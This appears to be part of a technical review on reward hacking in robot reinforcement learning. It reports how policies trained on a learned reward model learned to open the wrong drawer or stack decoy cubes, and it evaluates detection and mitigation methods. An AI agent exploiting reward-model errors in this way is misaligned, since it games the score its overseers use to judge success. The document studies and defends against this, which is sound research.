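Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler version of the drawer task, in which the robot learned only which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed to a frozen policy. In two runs with one learning algorithm, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

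The same formula shows why a rare mistake matters. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains an odd movement and scores 0.9, while every other episode scores 0.3. A test on 200 episodes has an 82% chance of including none with the movement. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would raise the share of episodes containing it to 29%.

Reinforcement learning follows the formula only roughly. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's 512 real episodes until the average score had risen as much as it did in the Robometer runs. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. For some other rewards, the predicted gain in success was about twice the real one. Reweighting only changes how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ones.

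The wrong-drawer case also complicates the usual account of over-optimisation, in which the agent moves away from behaviour that the reward model can score reliably. Robometer already misjudged 14% of the initial policy's episodes, and training only had to make that mistake more common.

### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only the initial policy's episodes, so it can be tested by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so whether it stacked the red cube or the decoy depended largely on where they were placed. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted whether decoy stacks would increase in each of three arrangements.

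| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the third arrangement, Robometer scored the red target clearly higher than the blue decoy. The policy used the same position for both decoys, so this difference outweighed the mistakenly higher score for the near-red decoy. When the robot trained on the simulator's record of correct stacks, decoy stacks disappeared in every arrangement.

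The result in the first arrangement is much larger than ordinary variation between runs, and getting all three predictions right is impressive. But a developer has to know which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 over all episodes, so the rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. The right comparison was with correct stacks, which averaged 0.73.

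Before training, a developer can check for reward hacking by running the initial policy, having someone label each plausible type of failure, and comparing the average score for each type with the average scores for the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 episodes for this check, while one training run used 5,040. The check misses failures that nobody thought to label and failures that the initial policy doesn't yet produce.

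### Using the score for less demanding work

Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate the harder a system optimises against it. Reinforcement learning is the hardest test because it exposes the model to whatever behaviour the agent discovers. They recommend testing a model first on selecting actions and rejecting known bad behaviour, then on small, controlled policy updates, and only then on full training.

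Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ attempts gives a policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 0.64 for the best of four and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. But a low divergence doesn't make selection safe if the highest-scoring attempts have the wrong outcome. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 drawer episodes from a second starting policy and the policies trained from it. Thirteen of the 16 episodes with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

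### Labelling the agent's new behaviour

Developers can label new episodes and retrain the reward model, as in the tower experiment. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that this can correct the wrong-drawer error. They trained a small classifier, called a verifier, on 384 labelled episodes to recognise success. Three quarters of the episodes came from policies from earlier development, including policies that had been optimised against a learned reward.

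Starting from the second policy, training on the verifier raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2 points. Training on Robometer from the same start raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two models' outputs gave no improvement over the verifier alone. At least on this task, a few hundred labels from the right task were therefore more useful than a general model trained on over a million recordings.

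The simulator supplied the verifier's labels, but for a physical robot a person would have to watch the episodes and label them. The verifier also judges whole episodes, so it can't replace a progress model on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds.

New labels also have to cover the right distinction. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the cause of each failure and the constraint it broke, such as a wrong destination. Luo and colleagues recommend examples of the robot performing the requested action on another object in the same scene. Otherwise, thousands more videos of robots missing the handle could improve the overall AUROC without teaching the network which drawer to reward.

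### Staying close to the starting policy

A KL penalty keeps the agent near a policy whose behaviour people have seen. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

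The drawer runs from the second starting policy show the same limitation. The divergence in this table is the average per decision.

| Reward and round | KL divergence | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Robometer, 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 points | +2.0 points |
| Robometer, 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 points | +2.7 points |
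| Robometer, 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Verifier, 40 | 2.45 | +15.9 points | −1.1 points |

Stopping Robometer's training earlier would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. The policy trained on the verifier moved further from the starting policy and did better on both measures, so distance alone didn't cause the harm. A KL penalty also wouldn't discourage opening the wrong drawer if the starting policy already does so.

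Continuing to imitate people works slightly differently, because their recordings show the correct drawer and pull the policy towards it. The Playhouse agent kept imitating throughout its training, and so did the agents of Ibarz and colleagues. Weak demonstrations can do harm, however. In the driving game *Enduro*, where the expert was relatively poor, the demonstrations made the trained agent worse.

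### Lowering scores on unfamiliar observations

Another approach is to make the reward model sceptical of the agent. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, train a network on an initial image, a current image and a goal image from demonstration videos. The target is the current frame's position between the other two, so frame 30 is 40% of the way from frame 10 to frame 60. The network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the agent receives

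$$r = \mu - 0.4\,H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, which rises with $\ln\sigma$. A prediction that is four times as spread out therefore costs the agent $0.4\ln 4 \approx 0.55$. This helps only if the network is unsure when it is wrong.

The main correction, which Ayalew and colleagues call push-back, happens during reinforcement learning. For images from the agent's own attempts, the network trains towards $0.9\mu$, where $\mu$ is its current estimate. If the network fits each new target exactly, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.72 and then 0.65, and after seven rounds it is less than half its original value. Training on the demonstrations continues at the same time, which should keep estimates for familiar scenes from falling in the same way.

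Push-back considerably improved learning on several of six simulated robot tasks, especially opening a door and using a hammer. Even without it, the method beat the alternatives on two tasks. The researchers used push-back only in simulation, not in their experiments with a physical robot.

The correction treats the agent as worse than the demonstrator even after it has learned the task. Suppose a finished task looks the same in both sets of images. The demonstrations set a target of 1 and push-back sets a target of $0.9\mu$. If both count equally and have the same spread, the estimate settles where

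$$\mu = \frac{1 + 0.9\mu}{2}$$

which is about 0.91. If the agent's images count four times as much, it falls to about 0.71. On the task of reaching a position, performance did decline after early success, and this was less pronounced without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that their method was penalising nearly expert behaviour. They propose varying the factor of 0.9 during training, which seems sensible, since a good agent needs less correction than a beginner.

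Push-back might help in the wrong-drawer case, because demonstrations of the correct task rarely show the upper drawer pulled far out. The experiments don't test this. Like the discriminator in Rank2Reward, push-back would also penalise good methods that nobody had demonstrated.

### Re-rendering the scene

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without new labels. After each simulated episode, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position and left the robot and the named object as they were. They then rendered the eight reward images again and gave them to the same Robometer model. In these new images, a robot that had opened the upper drawer appeared next to closed or barely open drawers.

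The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes scored about the same as before. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69% decoy stacks, the new scores produced none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained on the new scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward.

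Two control experiments help explain the repair. Wrong-object failures still increased when the images were rendered again without moving any objects, so the new images alone made no difference. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 because nearly every successful robot had also nudged another drawer.

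This fix is effective, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit each scene. It also works only if the agent has no good reason to move unnamed objects. If the robot has to move a chair to reach a shelf, putting the chair back in the re-rendered image would erase a necessary step and might show the robot standing inside the chair. If the robot knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer, re-rendering hides the damage. The method also can't correct mistakes about the named object, such as giving credit for a drawer that only looks open.

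### Keeping a true completion signal

When success is measured reliably, the robot does not ultimately gain reward by opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues trained the second starting policy with a reward at each step for the change in how far the middle drawer was open. Success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.6. This reward has the same form as the change in $U$, so the trouble with Robometer came from its score rather than the form of the reward.

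A developer can add learned progress to such a signal through potential-based shaping, but must measure success independently of the reward model. Robometer's success estimate crossed the threshold more often for the wrong drawer than for the right one, so using it to confirm success would not have corrected the error.

A sensor would be enough for one drawer, but a person would have to judge the final result of open-ended requests. Judging all 5,040 episodes of a training run would defeat much of the purpose of a learned reward. People could check a random sample, but the agent would then get the reliable reward only occasionally.

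### Stopping on an independent measure

Developers can also use human judgments of fresh episodes to decide when to stop optimising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this would mean stopping when the gold score peaks, even though the learned reward is still rising. Stopping prevents further damage but doesn't improve the reward model.

The measure has to include the failures that matter. In the drawer runs, success was still rising at every checkpoint, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have kept training. Counting wrong-drawer openings separately would have revealed the problem.

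Such counts need about 200 attempts before training and 200 after to detect a rise from 14% to 25% with 80% power. In an early test on the physical robot, wrong-object failures rose from 9 to 15 out of 40, which could have been due to chance. If developers use the same attempts to choose the best of many checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint will look somewhat better than it is, so they should test it on new episodes.
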